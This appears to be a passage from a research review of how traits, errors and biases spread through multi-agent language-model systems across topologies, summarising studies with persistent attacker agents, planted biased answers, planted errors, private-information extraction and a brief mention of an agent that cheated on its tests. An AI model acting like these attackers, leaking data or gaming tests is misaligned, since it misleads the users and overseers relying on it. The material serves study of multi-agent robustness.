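The number rule and the share rule give very different results for the four architectures. The table shows the smallest number of well-placed seeds that can convert all 13 agents, assuming all links run both ways and no agent drops the trait.

| Architecture | Agents adopt after two neighbors have | Agents adopt after half of their neighbors have |
|---|---|---|
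| Fully connected | 2 | 6 |
| Chain | 7 | 1 |
| Hierarchical | 9 | 3 |
| Hub-and-spoke | 12 | 1 |

Under the number rule, two seeds convert everyone in the fully connected group, but in the other designs they convert at most one more agent. In the chain, they can convert only an agent between them. In the hub-and-spoke system, two spokes can convert the hub, but the trait stops there because every other spoke reads only the hub. In the hierarchy, two workers can convert their leader, or two leaders can convert the manager, and the trait spreads no further.

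This limit follows from the absence of loops. Every new adopter needs two links to earlier adopters, and a network without loops has fewer links than agents, so *s* seeds can convert at most *s* − 1 others, however large the system is. Agents with only one neighbor cannot be converted, so the hub-and-spoke system needs 12 seeds.

Under the share rule, one seed anywhere in the chain converts the whole chain, because no agent has more than two neighbors. A seeded hub converts all its spokes, because each spoke reads only the hub. A seeded spoke converts no one, because it is only one of the hub's 12 neighbors. A seeded team leader converts its three workers but not the manager, which also reads two other leaders. In the fully connected group, an agent adopts only after six of its 12 neighbors have, so five seeds convert no one and six convert everyone.

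The fully connected group therefore goes from the easiest design to take over to the hardest. The order of the other three also changes but doesn't fully reverse. A randomly placed seed converts an average of 12 agents in the chain, 0.9 in the hub-and-spoke system, 0.7 in the hierarchy and none in the fully connected group.

In simple contagion, a trait in the hierarchy spreads furthest when it starts with the manager, but under the share rule the manager converts no one, because each leader also reads three workers. If the threshold drops to a quarter of an agent's neighbors, any single seed converts the entire hierarchy, while the fully connected group still needs three seeds.

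### What one model does

St-Onge, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2023) found in *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings* that data on how a trait spread can mislead researchers about which rule agents follow. In a badly ventilated office, for example, each sick person infects more colleagues, and more people are sick. An analysis that ignores ventilation will find that the risk rises faster than the number of sick people, which looks like complex contagion even though each contact carries an independent risk of infection. Vaid's networks of 256 agents may have had the same problem, since some of their shared tasks may have made cheating more likely than others.

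Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by measuring a single agent's response. They told Mistral 7B to act as a social media user trying to maximize engagement. In each prompt, they showed it a political post, told it that *m* of the *k* peers the user followed supported the post, and asked whether to reshare it. They repeated each question 200 times for every value of *m* at each of 147 values of *k* between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries for each of four posts.

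The answers followed neither a pure share rule nor a pure number rule. The agent shared at most 1% of the time when two of its ten contacts had shared, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had, even though the proportion was the same. The number of sharers didn't determine the answer either. With one sharer, the probability of sharing the post "The police should be defunded" was 69% for an agent with two contacts and 23% for an agent with three.

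An agent with more contacts needed more of them to share before it had an even chance of sharing too, but far fewer than a fixed percentage would require. It needed about 6 or 7 sharers out of 20 contacts (28–34%), 9 to 15 out of 50 (18–29%), and 12 to 18 out of 152 (8–12%).

This complicates the pattern in earlier experiments, where the number of peers seemed to matter for the first handful and the proportion after that. Here the proportion mattered even with two or three contacts, and the number still mattered with 150. The wording of the prompt may explain part of the difference. In the experiment by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, all the peers agreed, whereas this prompt also showed how many contacts had not shared.

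Evidence on people is mixed as well. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which the share of contacts that users needed before adopting did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had. But on Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any given message, because they received more messages and could pay less attention to each.

The measured response also gives a rough idea of how the 13 agents would behave. In a one-way chain, each agent reads a single neighbor, and the model nearly always shared when all of its contacts had. In a two-way chain, the next agent in line has one neighbor that has shared and one that has not. In that situation, the model shared "Migration must be stopped" only 4% of the time, but it always shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". Letting agents also read the agent after them could therefore stop one trait from spreading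 without affecting another.

For the post "Migration must be limited", the share of contacts needed for an even chance was between 37% and 46% for agents with three to five contacts and 29% for those with 20. An agent in the fully connected group, with 12 contacts, would therefore need roughly four or five sharers, which is closer to the six of the share rule than to the two of the number rule. In much larger groups, a small minority could be enough.

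### Repeated chances to adopt

Baumann and Starnini then simulated networks of 1,000 agents. An agent that declined to share a post had another chance whenever one more of its contacts shared it. Let *f(m, k)* be the probability that an agent shares in a single decision when *m* of its *k* contacts have. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

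F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

If an agent's chances of sharing at its first three decisions are 10%, 20% and 30%, it has about a 50% chance of having shared by the third, even though no single chance exceeds 30%. Agents with many contacts make more of these decisions before any given share of their contacts has adopted, so they are even easier to convert.

In Granovetter's terms, each agent behaves as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at random before the process starts, so identical copies of one model can act like a crowd of people with different thresholds.

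The formula assumes that an agent doesn't remember declining. In a real system, the earlier refusal usually stays in the agent's context, where it might lead the agent to stick to its decision or reconsider it.

### Tipping points by network and post

The table shows what share of agents had to start as seeds for a post to reach at least half of the network. Baumann and Starnini calculated these figures from the measured responses. In the network with hubs, a few agents have very many contacts, while most have three to five.

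| Post | Random links, 2 contacts on average | Random links, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs, about 6 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

Simulations in which the language model made every decision gave similar results. On the random network with five contacts, for example, the tipping points ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier than the calculation predicted.

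Going from two contacts to five made three of the posts easier to spread but made the gun post harder to spread. An agent with three contacts shared the gun post 82% of the time after just one of them had, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. In the sparse network, where most agents have few contacts, the gun post therefore spread almost like a simple contagion. Under Watts's condition, even a tiny seed could spread if each new sharer led to one more on average, counting only agents that a single sharer can convert. The gun post came close at 0.79, while the other posts were between 0.03 and 0.33. When an agent has more contacts, one sharer is a smaller fraction of them and has less effect.

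The four posts differed only in their text, with the model, prompt and networks held the same. Therefore, no ranking of architectures can hold for every trait, even when all the agents run on one model.

### Why averages mislead

Measuring one typical response and using it for every agent would take fewer than two million queries per post, but it can badly underestimate how many seeds a post needs to tip. Baumann and Starnini tested this shortcut by averaging the response to each fraction of contacts sharing the post over all the degrees in a network. On the network with hubs, the average predicted that every post would tip with at most 1% of agents as seeds, when the true figures were between 4.4% and 13.3%.

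The plain average counted each degree (number of contacts) equally, however many agents had it. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the network but 94% of the average. Those agents respond to smaller shares, so the average made the typical agent look much too easy to persuade. Giving more weight to common degrees reduced the error. Across all posts and networks, the predicted reach was off by an average of 14 percentage points with the plain average and 8 or 9 points with two weighted averages.

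The average could also underestimate sharing. For the gun post on the sparse network, it put the chance of sharing at 45% when a third of an agent's contacts had shared, but the true figure for an agent with three contacts was 82%, so the calculation failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the network. The direction of the error depends on the post, so no fixed correction can remove it. The error also grows near the tipping point, where a small change in each agent's response has a large effect on the outcome.

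Measuring agents in one large group did even worse in nearly every case. When Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts and matched it by share, every post took over every network from a seed of 0.5%. When they matched it by number, almost nothing spread. Results from experiments that measure how strongly agents follow the majority of a large group may therefore not carry over to agents that read only a few others.

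Averaging over degrees causes no error if every agent has the same number of neighbors, as in a fully connected group. In the hub-and-spoke system, the hub reads 12 agents and each spoke reads only one, so an experimenter would have to measure the response of an agent in each position to predict spread.

These results come from one small model, four posts and a single prompt. As in the earlier experiments, the agents saw only how many contacts had shared a post, not why. The warning about averages applies more generally, whenever agents with different numbers of neighbors respond differently.

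### Mixing models

The models that agents run on can matter more than the wiring. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) ran 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents judged statements about what medicines treat. Over ten rounds, each agent saw how many of its neighbors agreed, disagreed or were unsure. Half the simulations used random networks and half used small-world networks, which combine clustering with a few long ties.

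In experiments by Savcisens and colleagues, the share of agents holding the most common answer rose by 3 to 4 percentage points when all agents ran on one general model with different assigned roles. When the researchers added models trained on subjects such as medicine and chemistry, the share rose by 19 points on random networks and 17 on small-world ones. Part of this larger rise was possible only because the mixed groups started with less agreement. The type of network changed the size of some effects but never their direction, and its largest effect on the change in agreement was less than a fifth as large as that of adding the specialized models.

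The overall mix of answers in the group also predicted the final level of agreement slightly better than the answers of each agent's own neighbors did. However, random and small-world networks both give most agents several neighbors and several routes between them. Under either threshold rule, these two networks differ from each other much less than a chain differs from a fully connected group.

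## Chains and fully connected groups compared

Either a chain or a fully connected group can be harder for a trait to take over, depending on how agents respond to their neighbors. Results from experiments with language models are also mixed. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that false claims did less damage in a chain than in more connected systems. *Contagion Networks* reports that three agents weakened a preference in a chain and amplified it when fully connected. But when Chataigner and colleagues planted a biased answer in one of five agents, it changed many later decisions in a chain and very few in a fully connected group.

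The findings of Yu and Chataigner are compatible. A source at the end of a chain reaches only one agent directly, but that agent may hear from no other. In a fully connected group, the source reaches every agent directly, but each of them also hears from many others. Which design does better depends on how many sources there are, how long they persist and whether the other agents have already answered on their own. The comparison in *Contagion Networks* is much weaker evidence because it uses different standards for the two designs.

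### A persistent liar among six agents

Yu and colleagues connected six GPT-4o-mini agents in five ways. Each agent first answered a question alone. Then, in each of nine rounds, it read its neighbors' latest answers and reasons and updated its own. One agent was an attacker, instructed to defend a wrong answer and rebut anyone who disagreed. In the chain, links ran both ways and the attacker was at one end.

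The questions were 153 true-or-false statements of fact, 127 commonsense questions and 113 math problems. The table shows the honest agents' average accuracy at the end.

| Questions | Design | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Chain | 93.7% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Facts | Fully connected | 93.5% | 80.4% | 58.5% |
| Commonsense | Chain | 65.8% | 65.4% | 63.6% |
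| Commonsense | Fully connected | 63.8% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| Math | Chain | 87.6% | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| Math | Fully connected | 89.4% | 85.8% | 73.5% |

With one attacker, the chain led by 4 points on facts and 7 on commonsense. The fully connected group led by 2 points on math, but it had almost the same lead without an attacker.

A second attacker did far more harm in the fully connected group than the first had. On factual questions, one attacker reduced the group's accuracy by 14%. If the second had independently had the same effect, accuracy would have fallen to about 69%, but it fell to 58.5%. The same calculation predicts 53% on commonsense questions and 82% on math, and accuracy was again much lower than predicted on both. This looks like complex contagion, in which each honest agent read five others and found two wrong answers much more persuasive than one.

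The second attacker did little additional harm to the chain. The numbering in the paper's examples suggests that the two attackers were adjacent at the end. If so, still only one honest agent read an attacker's output directly.

Yu and colleagues conclude that less connected systems are safer, but the number of links doesn't explain their full ranking. A star with the attacker at its center did worst, with accuracy falling to 66.8% on facts and 53.5% on commonsense, even though it has fewer links than the fully connected group. The star's outer agents also seem to have formed a ring, because the paper gives it an efficiency (a measure based on the distances between agents) of 0.833, and a plain star of six agents would score 0.667. The attacker's position probably matters as well as the wiring.

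When agents were easier to persuade, the chain mainly slowed the loss of accuracy. In a repeat of the facts test with Claude 3 Haiku and one attacker, accuracy after two exchanges was 72% in the chain and 35% in the fully connected group. By the end, it had fallen to 29% in the chain and 19% in the fully connected group.

### Three agents and a matrix

*Contagion Networks* studies a less direct kind of influence. Its main experiments use three agents running on DeepSeek-chat. Each agent has a weight for each of five answering methods, such as working step by step or citing evidence. In every round, an agent answers a task using two of these methods, and another agent picks the better answer. The software then raises the winning method's weight by 8% and lowers the losing method's weight by 4%. The strength of a link is the size of the total change in the weights after 20 rounds, divided by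 the size of the original weights.

Average link strengths ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. For the chain, the paper multiplies the strengths of successive links. The product was 0.0055 in one run (0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191) and averaged 0.0126 over four runs, so the paper concludes that the preference dies out. For the fully connected group, the paper calculates a spectral radius of 1.39 from the matrix of link strengths and interprets any value clearly above 1 as a cascade.

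The value exceeds 1 only because the matrix has ones on its diagonal, which represent each agent's influence on itself. They raise the spectral radius by exactly 1. For example, two agents that influence each other with a strength of 0.1 have a spectral radius of 0.1 without the ones and 1.1 with them. Any loop of influence, however weak, would therefore count as a cascade. Without the ones, the value for the three agents is 0.39, far below the usual threshold of 1. The paper calls its criterion nearly tautological and recommends leaving out the ones in future. It also states that its classification of the two designs stays the same without them, but at 0.39 the fully connected group would count as damping.

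Putting ones on the diagonal would make sense if agents never lost a preference, because any loop would then lead to growth. But the chain in this experiment is also a loop, since its third link runs from the last agent back to the first. The spectral radius of a three-link loop is the cube root of the product of the link strengths. Here it is 0.18, or 1.18 with the ones, so the chain would also cascade by the standard that the paper applies to the fully connected group. Conversely, the fully connected group would damp the preference by the standard used for the chain, because the average strengths of any three successive links in the group multiply to less than 0.02.

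The paper also tested the fully connected group directly, in a single run. It used entropy to measure how evenly each agent spread its weights over the five methods. Entropy is highest, at 1.609, when all five weights are equal. The agents started there and ended 0.014 to 0.026 lower. Any change from equal weights, even a random one, would have lowered the entropy. In another of the paper's experiments, a single evaluator left an agent at 1.577, lower than any agent in the fully connected group.

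A more basic problem is that the link strengths measure how far an agent's weights moved, not whether they moved toward the evaluator's preference. In one comparison, the average strength was 0.202 with real evaluators and 0.134 when coin flips replaced them. In another, it was 0.149 with real evaluators and 0.169 with coin flips. Neither difference was statistically clear. The coin-flip matrix had a spectral radius of about 1.19, so random noise would also qualify as a cascade.

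The paper's result on evaluator committees is more useful, and it favors dense wiring. The strength of the evaluators' influence on an agent fell from 0.264 with one evaluator to 0.121 with two judging by majority vote, and to 0.073 with three. Over four runs, going from one evaluator to three reduced it by an average of 69%. The evaluators had almost identical preferences, so the paper attributes the reduction to averaging rather than diversity. Each agent in a fully connected group likewise receives input from more agents than in a chain. However, the committee test relies on the same noisy measure, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

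### One biased answer among five agents

Chataigner and colleagues intervened much more briefly than Yu. They replaced an agent's answer with a fixed one for one round, then let the agent answer normally again. Five agents read a person's record and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime within two years or would return to the hospital within 30 days. The researchers used 1,000 records for each of the three questions. The planted answer was always yes for men and no for women, justified by a crude stereotype. They ran every system with and without the planted answer and counted how many later decisions differed.

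The schedule depended on the wiring:

- In the chain, each agent answered once, after reading only the agent before it, and the last agent's answer was final.
- The cycle added a link from the last agent back to the first, which then updated its own answer and made the final decision.
- In the fully connected group, all five agents answered alone and then twice more after reading the other four. A majority vote settled the result.
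- The mesh worked like the fully connected group, but each agent read only three others.
- In the star, a central agent answered first, four outer agents answered after reading it, and the central agent read their answers and decided.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was the most susceptible. In the chain, a planted answer from the first agent changed 25% of the second agent's decisions, and one from the second agent changed 32% of the third's. In the fully connected group and the mesh, few decisions changed when one, two or three agents carried the planted answer. Even when four of the five agents carried it, only 12% of decisions changed in the fully connected group and 10% in the mesh.

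The effect on fairness followed the same order. Chataigner and colleagues compared how often the systems correctly answered yes for men and for women. The planted answers widened the gap between these rates by up to 70 percentage points in the chain, 61 in the cycle and 25 in the fully connected group.

Across the five models, however, agents often changed their decisions without adopting the bias. Only Qwen3-8B clearly moved toward the stereotype. In the chain, Gemma 4 12B changed its decisions in both directions about equally, and Gemma 4 26B moved away from the stereotype. Qwen3.5 9B changed many decisions, but mostly no more than it did between two runs without any planted answer. Random planted answers also changed many of Qwen3-8B's decisions, but with little net movement toward those answers. The study is therefore good evidence that chains are easier to disturb, but its evidence that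 bias spreads further in them comes mainly from one small model, and the effects on fairness shrank when that model reasoned before answering.

### The only voice or one of many

The difference may arise because the other members of a fully connected group dilute a lone agent's influence. It may also arise because the agents in that group had answered the question themselves before they read anyone else's answer, while most agents in the chain had no earlier answer to defend. Results from the different designs roughly separate the two effects. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over the three questions.

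| Agent | Had it answered before? | Planted answers among those it read | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second or third agent in the chain | No | 1 of 1 | 25% or 32% |
| Outer agent in the star | No | 1 of 1 | 27% |
| First agent in the cycle, at its final answer | Yes | 1 of 1 | 14% |
| Central agent in the star, at its final answer | Yes | 4 of 4 | 13.5% |
| Central agent in the star, at its final answer | Yes | 1, 2 or 3 of 4 | Almost none |

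A planted answer had roughly half the effect on an agent that already had an answer of its own. The effect fell almost to zero when the agent also saw answers that were not planted. The star's central agent hardly reacted when three of the four answers it received were planted, but it changed 13.5% of its decisions when all four were. For this model and this kind of bias, one unplanted answer seems to have been enough to prevent most of the effect.

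Having already answered protected the first agent less when the bias reached it indirectly. When the fourth agent in the cycle gave the planted answer, the fifth agent read it and wrote its own, and the first agent read only the fifth agent's answer. The first agent then changed 28% of its final decisions, twice as many as when it read the planted answer directly. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that it could recognize the crude stereotype but not a paraphrase of it. In the justifications they read, some agents explicitly rejected gender as a reason but still reversed their decision, for example by treating a woman's education and investment gains as insufficient evidence of a high income.

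The same trade-off between reach and influence appears in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. In the first exchange on facts, the honest agents' average accuracy dropped by 2.2 points in the chain and 4.5 points in the fully connected group. But only one of the chain's five honest agents had heard from the attacker. If the whole drop came from that agent, its own accuracy fell by about 11 points, more than twice the average drop in the fully connected group. This estimate is rough, because accuracy also slipped slightly in groups without an attacker. Still, it suggests that the chain did better because four of its honest agents had not yet heard from the attacker, even though the fifth lost more accuracy than agents in the fully connected group typically did.

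The two studies also average over different agents. Yu and colleagues include every honest agent, even those far from the attacker, while Chataigner and colleagues include only agents that the planted answer could have influenced. When the fourth agent in their chain has the planted answer, they count only the fifth, so the three agents it never reached do not lower the average. This is a sensible way to measure susceptibility, but it leaves out the main advantage of a chain, which is that some agents are never exposed.

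### Votes, rounds and persistence

In the denser designs, majority voting kept some changes by individual agents from altering the group's final decision. When four agents in the mesh carried planted answers in the second round, 10% of the later decisions by individual agents changed, but only 5% of the group's final decisions did. A chain lacks this protection because no other agent can outvote the last one. But voting does not explain the whole difference between the chain and the denser designs, since individual agents in the mesh and the fully connected group also changed fewer decisions than agents in the chain.

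The number of rounds matters more. Agents in Chataigner and colleagues' fully connected group read each other's answers twice. After two exchanges in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the two designs were almost level on facts, with 89.3% accuracy in the chain and 88.4% in the fully connected group. The gap grew to 4 points over the next seven exchanges. With two attackers, though, the fully connected group was 17 points behind after two exchanges, so short discussions protect it only when few agents are attackers.

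Extra rounds do harm mainly because the attacker is a committed agent that presents a new argument in every round to everyone linked to it. Even a small chance of persuading a listener in each exchange adds up over nine exchanges. In the study by Chataigner and colleagues, by contrast, the agents returned to answering normally after one round, and in the fully connected group the planted answer's effect on them shrank from one round to the next. A dense group can correct a passing mistake, but the same links give a persistent attacker repeated access to every member.

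The kind of trait may also contribute to the disagreement. Yu and colleagues tested bias too, by asking agents whether statements such as "All men are terrible communicators" were true. With one attacker, GPT-4o-mini agents answered correctly at least 99.8% of the time in every design, so almost no bias spread. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B agents fell from 96% to 69% in the chain and 70% in the fully connected group, which is not a meaningful difference.

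No experiment has yet varied the number of sources, their persistence and the number of rounds with the same agents and task, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement each factor explains. The trade-off between reach and dilution also depends on whether agents respond to the number or the share of their neighbors who show the behavior, and on whether senders have a fixed communication budget.

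### How a trait weakens along a chain

In a long chain, a trait is passed on many times. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it remains after each handover. They gave the first of six Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents a preference for a neutral-looking cue that the model associates with a particular animal, and told it to pass on its enthusiasm for the cue. After the conversation, they asked every agent for its favorite animal and discarded the few runs in which any message had named the animal.

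Conversations about unrelated cues also changed the agents' answers, so they served as the baseline. With cues linked to lions, the first agent named lions at 20 times the baseline rate. The figures for the next five agents were 6.3, 5.0, 3.3, 2.0 and 2.1. Most of the loss came at the first handover. If every later handover had removed the same share of the excess over baseline, the fourth agent would have named lions at only 1.4 times the baseline rate, instead of 3.3. Many simple models multiply one typical link strength along a chain, which can therefore make a trait appear to vanish too soon.

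Weckbecker and colleagues tested ten animals. The best cue raised the third agent's rate by a factor of 2.3 to 25, depending on the animal. By the sixth agent, the effect was statistically clear for only three of the ten. Sending replies back along the chain made no significant difference. The researchers also tried cues that made the model slightly more or less truthful on a multiple-choice test. The average accuracy gap between the two kinds of cue fell from 1.0 percentage point for the first agent to 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. All of these effects are relative to other cues, so an answer can still be rare even when the ratio is large.

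Some chains barely weaken a trait. Xie and colleagues planted an error in four-agent pipelines built with two common frameworks, and its final rate of spread was 100% with MetaGPT and 89% with LangChain. The agents in such a pipeline have different jobs, such as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer, and each builds on the work it receives. None of them starts with its own answer to the same question, so they lack the protection that an earlier answer gave agents in the cycle. Later agents may also see work from several earlier stages, so the same error can reach them more than once.

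### Between a chain and full connection

A system can also fall between a chain and a fully connected group. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with six fully connected agents running on GPT-3.5 and removed links at random until only a chain was left. At each stage, they tested the system on general-knowledge and reasoning questions. They took 500 questions that it normally answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and recorded how often the final answer became wrong. They also took 500 that it normally got wrong, gave one agent the right answer, and recorded how often the final answer became right.

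The effect of a wrong answer was up to 19% smaller in the chain than in the fully connected system. But the chain was also the worst at using a right answer, which had a 10.5% larger effect in the fully connected system. Accuracy was highest in systems with more links than a chain but fewer than full connection. Niu and colleagues reached a similar compromise in theoretical work on how many neighbors agents need to be accurate without letting errors spread.

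The 19% probably understates the chain's advantage against errors, because Shen and colleagues divide each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. An agent with five links counts only 45% as much as an agent with one, which makes dense systems look less sensitive to errors than they are. But they track only the final answer, so a sparse system could do well on this measure even if several agents adopted an error, as long as the error didn't reach that answer.

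"Fully connected" has an unusual meaning in this study. Agents speak in a fixed order, and each reads everyone who spoke before it but no one who speaks later in the same round. *COOP²* calls this arrangement a chain, and the pipelines that Xie and colleagues tested can work in much the same way. Two papers may therefore appear to disagree about chains when one has tested what the other calls full connection. Weckbecker and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues for contradictory claims, in one place that dense systems spread errors less and in another that sparse systems do. The second claim matches the data.

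Shen and colleagues recommend giving reliable agents many links and error-prone agents few. This requires knowing in advance which agents are reliable, so they trained a separate model to choose the wiring for each question. Choosing links well appears to be difficult, because two earlier methods for automatically removing links were no better than random wiring with a moderate number of links at limiting the spread of errors while letting useful information through.

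## Hub-and-spoke and hierarchical systems

Shen and colleagues recommend giving the most reliable agents the most links. Taken to the extreme, this produces a hub-and-spoke system, where everything passes through one agent. A trait that starts in a worker can reach other workers only through the hub, while a trait that starts in the hub can spread directly to every worker. In simulated populations of 10,000 agents, about 3% of the agents could typically overturn an established convention if they had the most links, but it took 35% if they had the fewest. Hierarchies have a similar weak point at the top. They resisted errors best in an experiment that put the fault in a worker and left the agent above it working correctly.

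### Where the trait starts

In the 13-agent system with a 0.3 chance of transmission per link, a trait that started at the hub spread to an average of 3.6 other agents, compared with 1.29 when it started at a worker. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of position using language models. They connected six agents either in a star or all to one another, and one attacker-controlled agent stubbornly argued for its own answer.

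They describe the agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology, in which people never entirely let go of their original opinions. Once beliefs stop changing, the model comes down to

belief = (1 − *c*) × original belief + *c* × average belief of neighbors

where *c* is the agent's openness to influence. Suppose that *c* is 0.6, honest agents start at 0 and the attacker stays at 1. If the attacker is the hub, each worker reads nobody else and ends at 0.6. If the attacker is a worker, the hub averages its view with those of four honest workers. The hub then ends at 0.17 and the honest workers at 0.10. In a fully connected group, all five honest agents end at 0.23.

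The experiments gave the same order, with the attacker's influence at 0.65 at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a fully connected group and 0.24 at the edge of a star. A star can therefore be safer or more dangerous than a fully connected group, depending on which agent the attacker controls. This helps explain why the star did worst in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, who put the attacker at its center.

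The hub protects workers from each other only if they aren't also linked directly. In *Topology Matters* (2025), one of six agents running on Llama 3.1 70B tried to extract private information from another. The leakage rate was 26 to 31% between the hub and a worker, but 13% between two workers. Adding a ring of links around the workers raised the rate between adjacent workers to 25%. Leaking a fact is different from adopting a trait, but both depend on the same links between agents.

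### What the hub does with a worker's output

A hub can forward what a worker sends, summarize it, check it, or use it only to decide what happens next. This choice affects how easily a trait spreads between workers.

If the hub forwards every worker's full output to all the others, it no longer protects them, because workers can pick up a trait from one another even if the hub never adopts it. Each worker is then exposed to every other worker, as in a fully connected group. With 13 agents and a 0.3 chance of transmission per link, a trait that starts with one worker spreads to an average of 11.6 other agents, compared with 1.29 without forwarding.

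Even without full forwarding, a central agent may not stop a claim from spreading. In the model that Xie and colleagues fitted to their experiments, a planted claim eventually reached every agent in the centralized system, compared with 98% in the decentralized mesh and 92% in the layered chain.

**Summarizing** can filter out a trait, because a short report may omit the reasoning or code that another agent would need to copy it. It can also filter out information that would correct the trait. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an inaccurate summary by a team's lead can erase correct findings from the agents below. It adds that an error stays local if the orchestrator checks workers against independent evidence, but spreads to all of them if the orchestrator broadcasts a mistaken premise. Summarizing may also disguise a trait. In the five-agent cycle that Chataigner and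 colleagues tested, a stereotype changed twice as many of the first agent's decisions when another agent had paraphrased it.

Checking by the hub only limits the spread of traits that start with a worker. If the hub catches three-quarters of the cases it would otherwise have adopted, such a trait gains 0.32 adopters on average instead of 1.29. A trait that starts with the hub still gains 3.6, because no agent checks the hub.

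An orchestrator can also notice a problem without stopping it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through failed runs of several systems, including Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of the team's progress. Magentic-One detected trouble in 41% of its failed runs, mostly because the ledger flagged loops, but it did not respond effectively. In 90% of its failed runs, it had evidence against the error and never used it. The study includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often the orchestrator's checks prevented a failure.

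Workers are most isolated when the hub decides what each one does without passing content between them. In *ODSA* (2026), the orchestrator never attempts the problem. It instructs fresh copies of the same model, and each copy sees only the problem and its own instruction. A trait in one solution can reach another worker only if the orchestrator includes that solution, or an idea from it, in a later instruction.

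But the orchestrator still chooses the final answer, so one agent's trait can end up in the product without spreading to any other agent. Hu and colleagues found that several orchestrators preferred to give work to an agent that cheated on its tests. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model that the damage from an error depends on where it enters and which output the system selects, as well as on the wiring.

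None of these arrangements protects workers from the orchestrator. *SemaClaw* (2026) notes that separate contexts partly contain a worker's errors, but an error in the orchestrator's decisions reaches every worker downstream before anyone can detect it.

### A game about words

Six agents are too few to show how much position matters when many agents have many links and others have few. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated thousands of agents playing the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In each encounter, two agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the scoring gives it no incentive to consider what the whole population does.

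Calling a language model for every encounter would be too expensive. An agent's choice depends only on its memory of up to five encounters, and with two words there are only 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues therefore gave each model a description of every possible memory and recorded the probability of each word in a table. Simulated agents then drew their choices from this table, and their behavior closely matched that of agents that called the model directly.

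The four models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and the eleven word pairs came mostly from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Groups often settled on a word their members had not initially preferred. A single Llama agent leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more moved toward "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every group that reached consensus chose the same word.

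In all of these groups, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, took the same tables and put populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks, where each agent met only its own neighbors. They compared four designs:

- a fully connected network
- an even network, in which every agent had four random links
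- a nearly even network, in which agents had at least four links and 4.8 on average
- a network with hubs, in which agents had at least four links and 8.6 on average, and a few had up to 100 (averages and maximum for 10,000 agents)

### How wiring affects consensus

GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4 agents generally reached consensus faster when they had more links. The fully connected network was quickest, followed by the network with hubs, the nearly even one and the even one. The difference depended on the words. With 10,000 QwQ agents, the even network took 12 times as long as the fully connected one to settle on "she" or "he", but only 1.3 times as long for "Mexican" or "American". Most of the delay disappeared well before full connection. When every agent had 16 links, QwQ took at most 1.8 times as long as in the fully connected network for any word pair.

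Llama departed from this order on eight of the nine pairs for which it reliably reached consensus, and completely reversed it on three of them.

The hubs usually agreed with their neighbors slightly earlier than other agents did, although they needed far more encounters to do so. To find out why the hubs agreed earlier, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every encounter while keeping each agent's number of links the same. The hubs' lead barely changed in the later stages. They were ahead because they had more encounters, not because of who their neighbors were.

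The wiring rarely changed which word won. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, populations of 100,000 always settled on "she" on the fully connected network and "he" on the even network.

Wiring could also determine whether consensus formed at all. Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when fully connected, but always did on the even and nearly even networks. When the researchers reshuffled the links, those networks no longer produced agreement. Agents apparently needed to meet the same few neighbors repeatedly to build local agreement that could spread.

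### How many committed agents it takes

Passaro and colleagues then tested how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. They started with 10,000 agents that agreed on one word and replaced some with committed agents that always used the other. They defined the critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of the runs.

In every condition, the critical mass was lowest when the committed agents had the most links and highest when they had the fewest, apart from some ties. The table gives the medians over all models and word pairs. It also shows what share of all link ends the committed agents held at that point, calculated from the published numbers of links per agent. (Each link has two ends, so an agent with 50 links holds 50 link ends.)

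| Position of committed agents | Network with hubs: critical mass | Share of link ends | Nearly even network: critical mass | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 3% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Random | 16% | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| Fewest links | 35% | 17% | 15% | 13% |

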